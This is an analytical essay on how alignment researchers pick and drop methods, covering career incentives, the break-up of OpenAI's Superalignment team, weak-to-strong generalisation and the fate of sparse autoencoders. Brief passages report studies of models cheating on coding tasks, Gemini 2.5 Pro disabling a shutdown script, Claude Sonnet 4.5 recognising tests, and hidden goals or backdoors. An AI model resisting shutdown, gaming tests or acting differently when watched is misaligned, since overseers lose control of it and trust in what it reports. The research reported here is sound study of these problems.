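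Wentworth thinks newcomers also avoid hard problems. They see the difficult part, don't know how to start, and switch to something easier. Afterwards they find a reason for the switch, or just notice that their friends treat the new work as useful. He would rather recruit people about as technically skilled as a physics postdoc and let them form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

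He assumes that the easy problems are mostly the wrong ones and points readers elsewhere for the arguments. He also says the selection would happen even if the easy problems were the right ones. So the model is a reason not to treat a topic's popularity as proof of its value, but it doesn't show whether the topics people left were any better.

Many readers disagreed. I think the best reply is that a lack of visible progress is itself evidence against a method. A researcher who gets no feedback for years can't easily tell whether the work needs patience or is wrong. One commenter guessed that persisting with unproductive ideas had historically been as big a problem in alignment as choosing easy ones.

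Another reply was that early progress on a hard problem often doesn't look like progress. Critics spent years dismissing neural networks as shallow pattern-matching, and most papers about them were useless, yet the field advanced very quickly. Wentworth answered that every field has plenty of poor work, and his complaint was that in alignment the poor work gets the most attention. He conceded that interpretability might be on course to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have.

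Other readers doubted his psychological explanation. One said that nearly all the alignment researchers they knew claimed to be working on the main problem, and that about 90% really were. This reader also suggested that pointing out a new difficulty earns respect in the field, so flinching from one would hurt a researcher's career.

Some researchers had felt the pressure themselves. One junior researcher said they were much happier after they stopped constantly pursuing papers, and that they would have stopped sooner if they hadn't depended on short grants that required visible progress. Another recalled colleagues around 2019 saying openly that the real problems were too hard and that they needed an income and friends, so they would do something vaguely related to safety. A physicist considering applying to MATS worried about being drawn into easy problems there. People who hadn't felt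 this pressure had less reason to comment, so we can't infer from these accounts how common it is.

Wentworth's model fits theoretical work better than it fits SAEs. Anybody with modest computing resources could train an SAE and show a list of interesting features, so a field that rewards tangible output should have kept them. It also seems odd that he chose debate as the easy option, given that Open Philanthropy's 2025 call gave debate no heading of its own. Theorists and grant applicants can disagree about whether a method is fashionable.

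### When advanced AI seems near

Long projects also become less attractive when people expect advanced AI soon. Suppose one project would take a year and another would take five years but be three times as valuable, and that either is worth nothing if advanced AI arrives before it is finished. If the chance of that is 5% each year, the short project has an expected value of 0.95 and the long one 3 × 0.95⁵, or about 2.3. If the chance is 30%, the values are 0.70 and about 0.50. They are equal at about 24%.

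A researcher who changes projects for this reason is responding to an argument rather than fashion, at least if they have thought about the 30% figure for themselves. But if everyone has picked up the figure from the same few colleagues, one mistake could drive people away from every slow method, including those with no bad results.

The calculation also depends on the quick project being useful. One of Wentworth's supporters thought that working through easy problems would eventually solve alignment but would take far too long. On that view, the quick project is worth very little no matter when AI arrives, and a close deadline is a reason to start on the hard problems now.

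### Leaving is expensive too

These disadvantages will drive researchers away from a method only if they outweigh the disadvantages of leaving it. Two large studies of other sciences provide some evidence on this, though neither measures fashion directly.

*Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013) used about 6.5 million abstracts to study how biomedical chemists choose what to work on. The researchers counted two chemicals as linked if both appeared in the same article. From 1983 to 2008, only 14.2% of the links were new, and the rest repeated earlier ones. That share barely changed over the period, although possible new links went from 22 to 188 times as numerous as known ones.

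New links brought more citations on average, but projects that look for them probably fail more often. The last column of this table shows how often each type of project would need to be published to get as many citations per attempt as a conservative project that succeeds 80% of the time, a rate I assumed.

| Project | Mean citations if published | Success rate needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeats known links only | 8.38 | 80% |
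| Has a new link between known chemicals | 11.00 | 61% |
| Introduces a new chemical | 12.90 | 52% |

Foster and colleagues think it unlikely that novel projects succeed this often, so a chemist who wants citations should usually choose safer projects. They couldn't check the success rate because failed projects don't produce abstracts. Winners of 137 scientific prizes did more novel work than other authors, and Foster and colleagues suggest that the hope of such recognition keeps some researchers taking the risk.

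This supports the idea that people who need steady output avoid work that may produce nothing. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* gives the example of a young researcher who has to publish often and therefore chooses incremental experiments. But in this study, a link counts as known no matter how long ago it was published, so a chemist who spends a whole career on a topic everyone else has left can be classed as fully conservative.

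The other study, *The pivot penalty in research*, by Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues, appeared in Nature in 2025. It measures how far researchers moved from their earlier work in millions of papers, by comparing the journals cited in each paper with those the same researcher had cited before. About 7.4% of the papers closest to a researcher's earlier work were in the most-cited 5% for their field and year, compared with about 2.2% of those furthest away. Hill and colleagues found a similar penalty in patents and in nearly every field, and it had grown over five decades.

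Researchers who change direction may already have been struggling, which would make moving look worse than it is. Hill and colleagues therefore also looked at researchers who had an outside reason to move, such as those who had built on a paper that was later retracted, and found a penalty there too. A retraction is more severe than a negative result, but it leaves people who relied on the earlier work in a similar situation.

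Scientists behave as if they expect this penalty. *Analysis shows that scientists change their research interest in patterns with three distinctive features* (Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, 2017) reports that few scientists leave their original focus, and that those who do move gradually and tend to take favourite topics with them. This fits Myers's finding that funders have to offer a lot to get biomedical scientists to change topic.

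On this evidence, the usual mistake in science is staying with a method too long. The career penalties for staying might correct that mistake, as in the row of the first section's table where incentives offset habit.

I doubt that the two cancel out evenly. The move from SAEs to probes is probably short by the Nature study's measure, while the move from agent foundations to jailbreaks is probably long. Seniority also matters, because a fellow who has spent ten weeks on a method loses almost nothing by switching, while someone with ten years' experience could lose most of what makes them employable.

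If researchers left their methods to protect their careers, junior SAE researchers should have left first and senior theorists last. If both groups left at the same speed, I would look for another explanation, such as the evidence itself or a change in how soon people expected advanced AI.

### What would make it cheaper to stay

James Evans, who co-wrote the chemistry study, suggests rewarding groups instead of individuals, or funding people rather than projects so that they can spread risk across their own work. The second idea would suit alignment well. A researcher could spend four days a week on a popular method and one day on an unpopular one, and would still have recent, recognisable results to show an employer. But five people who each give a day a week would probably achieve less than one person working full time, and there might be no one who feels responsible for keeping the code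 working.

Longer grants for newcomers would help more directly. Someone from MATS, commenting on Wentworth's post, wrote that fellows ideally wouldn't have to write competitive grant applications so early, and hoped to let some of them explore for one or two years. This would cost more per person, and some fellows would spend two years on something hopeless. I still think it would be worthwhile for a few people working on methods that can't show results in ten weeks.

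I am less keen on Wentworth's separate community. Its members would not have to keep justifying themselves, but the people who joined would already be convinced that the mainstream is wrong, and strong convictions combined with little contact did harm in Zollman's models.

The newest option is to let AI agents do the testing. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) described language models doing alignment research on their own. Their task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% of the performance gap in five days, while human researchers recovered 23% in seven days (Jengar, *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task*, 2026). The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, and the run cost $18,000.

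In August, Anthropic reported in *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* that Claude had found improvements for all ten alignment failures it worked on, without making the models less capable. The best methods also worked on tests the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the starting score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. These are Anthropic's own results about its own model, and in both this project and the earlier one, the agents had a score to improve.

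Repeating a published comparison should be easier than that, because the data, the baseline and the score already exist. An agent could train new SAEs whenever a major open model came out and compare them with probes on the DeepMind team's harmful prompts. Even at the full $18,000, a rerun would cost 9% of the $200,000 maintenance grant in the previous section, not including the cost of paying someone to check it. The method's supporters could then cite new results, and its critics would have to update their objections.

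Someone would have to watch how the agent spent its effort, because an agent told to make SAEs work could easily compare them with a weak baseline, like the one in Kantamneni and colleagues' side experiment. A person should set the same tuning budget for both methods in advance.

Agents won't necessarily choose neglected methods on their own. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes a January 2026 *Nature* study of 41 million papers, in which Evans and colleagues found that AI tools favoured well-established fields over new ideas. That study was about scientists who use AI, and a funder can tell an agent which method to test. But without that instruction, cheap research may just make popular methods more popular.

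Automated reruns might mainly benefit the person in charge of them. Looking after a yearly rerun could take a few days and fit into an ordinary interpretability job, so nobody would have to commit their career to SAEs to find out whether the method had improved.

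## What happens to a method when its leading researchers leave?

A method's leading researcher is much harder to replace than someone who does a yearly rerun, which any competent interpretability researcher could take over. Losing that leader can do three kinds of damage at once.

When a method's leading researcher leaves, the remaining researchers lose someone who knew which unpublished experiments had failed, which were close to working, and how to train a newcomer. They also lose the leader's ability to win computing time and posts and to protect the team from managers with other priorities. Both losses reduce what they can achieve, so they may be right to leave too, however promising the method was. Outsiders may also take the departure as a sign that the method doesn't work. This changes only what people believe about the method, and they may be wrong, since the leader may have left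 over pay or a quarrel.

A leading researcher's departure is weak evidence against a method in a field where people often change jobs for other reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method has a 50% chance of being worthwhile. Its leader has a 20% chance of leaving in any year for unrelated reasons, and a 30% chance of leaving if the method is failing. If the leader leaves, confidence in the method should drop from 50% to 40%. If the chances of leaving were 2% and 12% instead, it should drop to 14%. If the leader takes up the same method somewhere else, confidence should probably rise.

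### Weak labels for a strong model

The best-known case is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company set up in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. One of the team's main methods was weak-to-strong generalisation, which involves training a stronger model on a weaker model's labels.

The method addresses a problem that will arise if models become much more capable than people. Nobody can reliably check a million lines of complicated code, so human feedback on such work will contain mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., December 2023) studied this problem by letting a small model stand in for the human. The researchers trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained the larger model on correct labels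 to provide a ceiling for comparison.

The larger model, or student, could simply learn to copy its teacher's mistakes. The hope was that it already understood the task from reading huge amounts of text, so that even poor labels would be enough to show it which task people wanted done. Burns and colleagues measured success by the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

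If the teacher gets 60% of answers right, the student gets 75%, and the ceiling, which is the student's score when trained on correct labels, is 90%, then the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that only matched its teacher would score 0, and one that reached the ceiling would score 1.

On 22 sets of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model taught it. The team then added a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the teacher's. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. On the invented scale above, the student would go from 67.5% to almost 84% correct.

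Results were weaker on other tasks. On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to zero with the weakest teachers, though it could exceed 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. On reward modelling, the task closest to the method's intended use, a model learns which of two ChatGPT replies people prefer. Students there usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap. The paper describes its techniques as proofs of concept and warns that the experiments may make the problem look too easy, since the strong models had already been trained on plenty of human-level work on these tasks. These results and caveats could have given researchers good reason to lose interest in the method in 2024.

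### Why the team broke up

Leike and Sutskever resigned within days of each other in May 2024, and neither blamed weak-to-strong generalisation. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for some time and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. OpenAI dissolved their team that week and reassigned the remaining members, about 25 people.

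Outsiders had some reason to distrust what departing staff said or didn't say. Under OpenAI's separation agreements at the time, they could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said OpenAI had never enforced this clause and would change it. The clause would have discouraged complaints about the employer, but it gave nobody a reason to hide doubts about a training method.

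OpenAI's Superalignment team seems to have lost the company's support before it lost its researchers. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six sources who said that the team never received anything close to this, and that managers routinely rejected its requests for extra capacity. One said the lack of computing power had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

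The size of the shortfall is unclear. According to one source, nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year at first and most of it at the end. Tech Brew, a business newsletter, cites a *New Yorker* report that the team got 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. That would clearly break the promise on the first reading but would be consistent with the last. In its announcement, OpenAI also promised the computing power for work on the problem, not for this team alone, and expected many teams to contribute. The rejected requests are therefore better evidence of weak sponsorship than the percentage is, although all the sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

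Five of the sources said that the team's shortage of computing power grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then on OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days. Sutskever gave up his board seat and never came back to work, and the sources said that the team had lost the only member with enough influence to get it computing power. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If so, even a co-founder's support had helped the team less than it appeared to.

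More people left OpenAI over the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher there, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 16 remained of some 30 people who had worked on the safety of future, more general AI. He described the departures as people individually giving up. He suspected they shared his view that OpenAI was unprepared for what it was building, but he couldn't speak for all of them. If 14 of 30 people leave a company within months, mostly over how it is run, outsiders can learn little about any one method from a resignation. Suppose a failing method would have raised the chance of leaving from 47% to 57%. A departure should then lower confidence in the method only from 50% to 45%.

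Seven of the paper's twelve authors left in under nine months. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov left in April, and Leike, Sutskever, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeff Wu had gone by the end of August.

A team's work can continue after the team is dissolved. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) notes that Google and Meta had also spread safety staff across the company, arguing that this was better than keeping the work in a silo. Critics replied that only a dedicated team gets resources and a say in decisions. Holmes defended the reorganisation in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* but granted that critics had reason to be sceptical. Kokotajlo himself said that some of the remaining staff had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. The critics seem to have the better argument when a method still needs its own large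 experiments, because someone has to request the computing power every quarter.

### Where the work went

Leike joined Anthropic the same month he left OpenAI and announced that his new team would work on weak-to-strong generalisation, among other things. Kirchner also went to Anthropic. Both co-authored *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents recovered 97% of the performance gap and human researchers recovered 23%. So OpenAI lost two of the people who knew the method best, but they kept working on it at Anthropic. The originators of debate had earlier left OpenAI and likewise continued their work on that method elsewhere.

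The later results are also a better guide to the method's value than anyone's resignation, and they are mixed. Wen and colleagues found their 97% solution with two small models on one set of chat preferences. It carried over to tests in mathematics and coding, but another of the agents' ideas worked for mathematics and failed for coding. When the team tried one of the better ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they didn't draw out the larger model's knowledge well enough, because they tried only a very simple form of questioning.

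Some related work continued at OpenAI under other names. In March 2025, Bowen Baker, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, and colleagues reported that GPT-4o could catch the more capable o3-mini cheating on coding tasks by reading its written reasoning. The weaker model monitored the stronger one rather than training it, so a search for "weak-to-strong generalisation" would probably miss the paper.

OpenAI had also paid outsiders to study the method. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million programme run with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, listed weak-to-strong generalisation first among its interests. It offered $100,000 to $2 million to laboratories, nonprofits and individuals, and one-year fellowships worth $150,000 to graduate students. Applications closed on 18 February 2024, according to For Our Posterity's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, and OpenAI promised answers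 within four weeks. A student could therefore have been partway through a fellowship when the Superalignment team broke up and could no longer be consulted. The money would have supported outside work for a while after that, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have run a second round.

A year later, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025), part of the prominent yearly survey behind *Methodology*, listed only four outputs on the method and estimated that the equivalent of 2 to 20 people were working on it full time. None of the 2023 paper's authors appears on any of the four outputs.

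That count misses at least four studies from 2025 that appear in the reference lists of three later papers. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) cites one from ICML and one from NeurIPS, both machine learning conferences. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) cites another from ACL, the main conference on computational linguistics, and *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites one from the Conference on Language Modeling. These four double the total to eight, even without a systematic search. The survey's compilers spend only about two hours on each agenda and look for safety work, whereas several of the missing papers are learning theory.

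Two of the four outputs have weak-to-strong generalisation in their titles, and the other two concern oversight and the similarity of models' mistakes, so a different compiler might have counted two papers or twenty. Since the list covers a single year, it can't show that work declined after the team dissolved. It does show that a reader who relied on the best-known survey of the field would have found no sign of the people who started the method.

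The academic work has also advanced the method. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network to predict, from the teacher's internal activations, which of the teacher's labels are correct, then trains the student only on labels predicted to be correct. In tests of world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, these students matched and sometimes beat students trained on correct labels. Training the network presumably requires some examples with known answers, which may be scarce where people can't check the work. Still, results like these should have become rare if the departures had ended work on the method.

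Weak-to-strong generalisation was unusually well placed to survive the departure of its leading researchers. Burns and colleagues released code, and they pointed out that anyone can run the experiment with any pair of models and without paying human labellers. A university group could therefore continue the work without OpenAI's computers or Leike's permission. If the method had worked only on the largest models, research on it would probably have stopped when its sponsor withdrew support.

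### Lee Sharkey and the move from activations to weights

Lee Sharkey's group gave up SAEs because of problems with the method itself. Sharkey had helped bring SAEs to language models. In December 2022, at the company Conjecture, he, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published an early report on using them to separate features. In 2023 he co-founded Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and led its interpretability work. Later that year he co-wrote one of the two papers that made SAEs popular. As late as May 2024, his group at Apollo published an improved way to train them.

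In January 2025, Braun, Lucius Bushnaq, Stefan Heimersheim, Jake Mendel and Sharkey published *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, which introduced a method that splits a model's weights into components, rather than its activations as an SAE does. Activations change with every text, while weights are numbers learned in training and then fixed. The components add up to the original weights, so if a weight is 0.7, one component might contribute 0.5 and another 0.2. The components are trained to be as simple as possible, with only a few needed for any one input. Ideally, each would then correspond to one thing the model can do.

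The group's objections to SAEs were largely theoretical. An SAE lists the active features without showing how the network computes them, and it leaves part of the activations unexplained. A larger SAE may also split one feature into several, so it's unclear which features are the basic ones. Sharkey had some experimental support for this last objection. In a study he co-wrote with Neel Nanda and others, a feature for Einstein broke down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people.

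Garriga-Alonso lists the group's change of direction among the reasons people came to doubt SAEs. The change was fairly good evidence against them, because someone who had helped develop the method had stated his objections, and these didn't depend on Gemma Scope or on any test with linear probes. But it didn't prove that the alternative was better, since the new method had so far worked only on toy models.

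The group probably didn't copy the DeepMind team, because it must have started the new work well before January 2025 and DeepMind's team announced its own change in March. The researchers also changed methods before they changed employers. Braun, Bushnaq and Sharkey published the first version at Apollo and a more scalable one in June 2025 at Goodfire, the interpretability company that had used SAEs in its products. Nothing public suggests that they lost a grant or had trouble finding work. They seem to have made a considered decision to apply their interpretability skills to a neighbouring problem.

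Even Sharkey's exit wasn't complete, since Sharkey's name is on two of the 2025 papers that Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists under *Sparse Coding*, its category for SAEs and related techniques. One is the paper with the Einstein example, and the other describes software for studying models of images and video.

### How much depends on one mentor

Garriga-Alonso attributes much of the popularity of SAEs to Nanda's charisma and to the number of enthusiastic young people he was mentoring. The sparse-coding list supports part of this. Nanda is an author of 12 of the 43 outputs it shows, or 28%. The survey gives a total of 44, one more than the list shows, so his true share is between 27% and 30%. The next most frequent author, Nora Belrose, has five outputs, none of them with Nanda, and the two account for 40% of the list between them.

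If one person who writes 28% of the papers on a method changes his mind about it, the number of papers could fall by more than a quarter while everybody else carries on as before. An outsider who saw only the totals might think the whole field was leaving.

A researcher's share of authorship doesn't measure how much a method depends on them. Nanda is the last author on 11 of the 12 papers, a position that in machine learning usually goes to the supervisor. The papers have nine different first authors, who presumably did most of the experiments. If Nanda stopped working on SAEs, those nine would still know how to train one, but they might lack someone to help them choose a good problem, read their drafts and recommend them for jobs. The next group of trainees would lose the same help.

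The 12 papers also express different views of SAEs. They include new kinds of SAE, a benchmark for comparing them, and a study by Kantamneni and colleagues that found SAEs had no consistent advantage over ordinary probes. Nanda's influence spread the method and later helped spread doubts about it. Papers take months to write, so work on several of those from 2025 probably began before his team changed direction. The list therefore doesn't reliably show what his trainees did afterwards.

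### When a leading scientist dies

Cases like these can't show how much damage a departure causes, because whatever made the leader leave may also have driven others away. If a method is failing, its leader may resign and others may stop publishing on it without either event causing the other. Two studies of biomedical science avoid this problem by looking at leading scientists who died.

If a field changes after a leading scientist dies unexpectedly early, compared with similar fields whose leaders lived, the likely cause is the loss of the person. The timing of such a death is unrelated to how the research was going, and colleagues don't take it as evidence that the scientist's method was a dead end.

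In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied 112 eminent life scientists who died prematurely and unexpectedly. They compared these scientists' co-authors with similar co-authors of living stars. After the death, the co-authors' output, adjusted for journal quality, fell by 5–8% on average and did not recover. The decline depended more on how close a co-author's subject was to the star's than on how near they worked to each other. This suggests that the co-authors had relied on the star's ideas more than on help with running a laboratory, which points to skill more than sponsorship, in the terms used above.

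A drop of 5–8% is modest for the loss of a leading collaborator. But it is an average over people who mostly had their own positions and grants, and a fellow whose only mentor leaves could lose far more.

The later study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, compared the narrow subfields of 452 stars who died early with similar subfields whose stars survived. After a star died, former collaborators published about 21% fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published about 9% more. The newcomers' papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

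These changes can cancel out. If collaborators had written 30 of a subfield's 100 papers each year and outsiders the other 70, the collaborators would now write about 24 and the outsiders about 76. The total would be the same, but more of the papers would come from outsiders, who drew on other literature and often brought different ideas. Azoulay and his co-authors found little sign that stars had used journals or funding committees to block rivals. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leader who was still around. They entered less readily where the star's collaborators formed a close group or controlled journals or funding committees.

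Weak-to-strong generalisation looks a little like this. Its founders are missing from the 2025 list, and university groups have taken their place. But those groups may have taken up the method because the paper and its code were public, and they might have done so just as quickly if the Superalignment team had continued.

A leader's departure could do more harm in alignment than in biomedicine. Perhaps only a handful of people in the world are trained to work on a given alignment agenda, whereas a biomedical subfield can draw on many trained people nearby. Unlike a scientist who dies and leaves behind a laboratory and colleagues, a researcher who resigns can recruit the best of those colleagues, as new employers often hope. Outsiders also interpret a resignation as a judgment on the method. The two studies exclude that effect by design, so they don't measure its size. But a leader who moves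 can keep publishing, answer questions and train people elsewhere, as Leike has done.

### Leaving a method in working order

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves ‘Superalignment Team,’ Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization* reports that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took over as scientific lead for alignment. By late August he had left too. One replacement isn't much protection when the reasons people are leaving still apply. It would have been safer to give two or three people the authority to ask for computing power while Sutskever was still there. It would also have been safer to promise the team a specific number of chip-hours per quarter, so that it could at least show what it was owed.

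A successor also has to keep people from all working on the same ideas. When Wen and colleagues ran their nine AI agents without assigned research directions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas, such as having a model learn from its own labels. Assigning directions led the agents to explore more widely, improve faster and reach a higher score. People may behave differently, but a group that loses the person who assigns problems could narrow its work in the same way without anyone intending it.

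Departing leaders could reduce false signals by writing a short note saying whether their opinion of the method had changed and on what evidence, which unpublished experiments had failed, and what they would try next. Sharkey's group published much of this information in a paper, and Leike included some of it in a sentence of his announcement about his new team. A leader in a dispute with an employer may not be free to discuss the company, but could often still discuss the science. Some leaders would prefer not to admit doubts about a method that colleagues still depend on, so the notes would be more credible if all departing leaders wrote them, whether or not things had gone badly.

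Open tools reach people whom the leader never met. The sparse-coding list includes SAEBench, a common set of tests for SAEs, and Prisma, the software for image and video models. Wen and colleagues released their code, datasets, baselines and testing environment, so another group can check the 97% figure without Anthropic's help. Such tools go out of date unless somebody maintains them, and they don't replace the judgement of an experienced mentor.

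A public test and working code may still be a better investment than a carefully chosen successor. The successor will usually come from the leader's own circle, and in the 2019 study a close circle was one of the things that kept newcomers out. With the test and code, a newcomer who thinks the circle has been using the method badly can show it in a few weeks.

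## Did researchers abandon sparse autoencoders after the negative results of 2025?

By 2025, SAEs had public tests and working code, so newcomers could have continued the work even if every well-known SAE researcher had left. Garriga-Alonso thought people had turned against the method too strongly, but his evidence was what colleagues told him, which may not have matched what they did. After March 2025, a group could have stopped using SAEs altogether (exit), done less research on them (reduction), stopped studying them but kept them as one tool among many (absorption), or done more with them than before (growth).

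### How many papers can an abandoned method produce?

Researchers do not seem to have abandoned sparse autoencoders. The yearly survey by Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety estimated that 50 to 100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on sparse coding in the year to November 2025, while the average agenda has fewer than nine. Shallow Review's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates 30 to 60 FTEs for the approach that DeepMind's interpretability team moved to.

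The two ranges add up to 80 to 160 people, though some people probably belong in both categories. That total is plausible but perhaps a little high, since Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* guessed in mid-2025 that there were fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers worldwide.

The survey's 44 outputs on sparse coding are weaker evidence than the headcount, because papers take months to write. Suppose researchers had been publishing 4.4 SAE papers a month, each paper took six months, and everybody stopped starting new ones on 1 April 2025. Unfinished papers would have kept coming out until the end of September, so the survey's year would still have contained ten months of normal output. That would have been 44 papers, only nine fewer than the 53 in a full year without a halt.

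In that example, no SAE papers would have appeared after September 2025, so papers from 2026 are a much better test. Nobody seems to have published a quarterly count of SAE preprints, but a University of Luxembourg survey published in October 2026 can serve as a substitute. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) covers 138 studies and cites about 110 works in its main text. By my count, 17 of those works are dated 2024, 42 are dated 2025 and 50 are dated 2026, though almost three months of 2026 remained when the survey came out.

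These numbers probably exaggerate the growth. Surveys tend to cite recent work, and a few of the 110 works concern other methods. Official dates can also be later than a work's first appearance. Heap and colleagues' study of random models first appeared in January 2025 but counts as 2026 here. So does CRISP, a technique that uses SAEs to make a model forget things, which was already on the 2025 list.

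Using the date when a preprint first appeared avoids this problem. At least seven of the 50 works from 2026 are SAE preprints first posted between April and September of that year, on subjects from hallucinations to hidden backdoors. *SoftSAE* (2026), which appeared in May, introduces a new kind of SAE that adjusts the number of active features to each input. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), on generating explanations of SAE features, followed in August.

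Three more preprints came out in October. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is about whether training finds the same features each time. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) examines whether features that predict a model's mistakes also affect its answers. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses SAEs to detect machine-written text.

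That makes twelve preprints found without a systematic search, all posted more than a year after the DeepMind team's negative results. Lamsiyah and colleagues also cite at least five papers with sparse autoencoders in their titles from ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, and three from ACL 2026. So SAE research as a whole didn't stop. Its share of AI research may still have fallen, since AI research is growing too, and these papers don't show whether the people who left were alignment researchers.

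### DeepMind's second set of SAEs

The Google DeepMind team that lowered the priority of SAEs in March 2025 released a much larger collection of them nine months later. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), announced on 19 December, covers every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The team stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total. DeepMind believes this is the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI company.

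The collection has SAEs for three sets of activations in each layer of each model. It also has transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but approximate what one component of the model does to its input. Transcoders make it easier to trace how one feature leads to another.

Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025, the same month as the negative results, so the team probably did most of the work on Gemma Scope 2 after deciding to do less research on SAEs. *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), describes the release as a response to "a surge of recent work using SAEs". The team had some reason to emphasise demand for a tool it had just built, but it would be unlikely to have built the tool if it thought everyone was abandoning SAEs.

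The team didn't reverse its decision, though. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, it repeats that it has "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs" and hopes others will find the collection useful. DeepMind was doing less to invent better SAEs but still supplying them to anyone who wanted them. The new SAEs also use a recent training technique that corrects some flaws in the first collection.

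The release also made it easier to keep working with SAEs, because a lone researcher studying Gemma 3 can download a set instead of training one. McDougall and colleagues describe training SAEs as costly compared with probing or steering. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page shows how to load an SAE for one of the Gemma 3 models with a standard software library. The exercises in ARENA, a training course for alignment engineers, were also due to switch to the new collection, so people entering the field will probably keep learning to use SAEs.

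### The pragmatic vision

Earlier in December, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues explained the team's wider change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had given up their old goal of almost completely reverse-engineering models because progress towards it, by them and by others, had disappointed them. Most existing methods also struggled with the behaviour that now mattered most, which involved large models, long chains of reasoning and agents in complicated environments. Meanwhile, more capable models had made it possible to study problems like deception directly.

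The team now wants researchers to choose a safety problem first, then measure progress on a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that stands in for the problem. It also wants them to try the simplest methods first. In one of the team's own projects, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it clearly that shutting down took priority, it always complied, so they never needed to examine its activations.

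Nanda's team takes its main example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's usual tests, but it had become very good at recognising tests. Researchers compared its activations on a prompt that suggested a test and one that suggested a real user, and subtracted the difference while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did not beat this method, which needed only one pair of prompts. Nanda's team admits that in 2024 it would have expected SAEs to help with this kind of abstract concept.

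The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and now thinks it measured the wrong thing. It tried to approximate activations more accurately with fewer features, and after six months it had learned little about whether SAEs were useful. It learned much more from practical tasks. Speaking in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* the day after the post came out, Nanda said that SAEs were "actually pretty great" for generating unexpected hypotheses but lost to simpler methods when researchers already knew which concept they wanted.

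The post is a measured reassessment of SAEs. It gives examples of discoveries made with SAEs and related methods, including a goal that researchers had hidden in a model. It repeats the view of Nanda's team that the field had over-invested in SAEs, but adds that they aren't useless. The team remained keen on SAE research that might reveal a scheming model, but warned that this topic was "not very neglected". This suggests that, as of December, the team didn't think most researchers had left SAEs after March.

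The post also calls on other researchers in industry and academia to join the pragmatic approach, but it says that ambitious reverse engineering is "one bet among several" and need not stop. The team thinks some of the field should follow its curiosity, though its members disagree about what fraction.

This advice has no obvious stopping point. Suppose that 70 of 100 interpretability researchers are working on full reverse engineering and the right number is 40. The first 30 who move to practical tasks improve the balance, and any who follow make it worse. But each of the 70 could reasonably conclude that they are "the marginal interpretability researcher" who should move. The post gives no number for how many should stay, and the team says it finds it hard to tell whether the ambitious approach is overcrowded. A sentence like "we would change our advice if fewer than 40 people were left"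 would have helped, even if the number were a guess.

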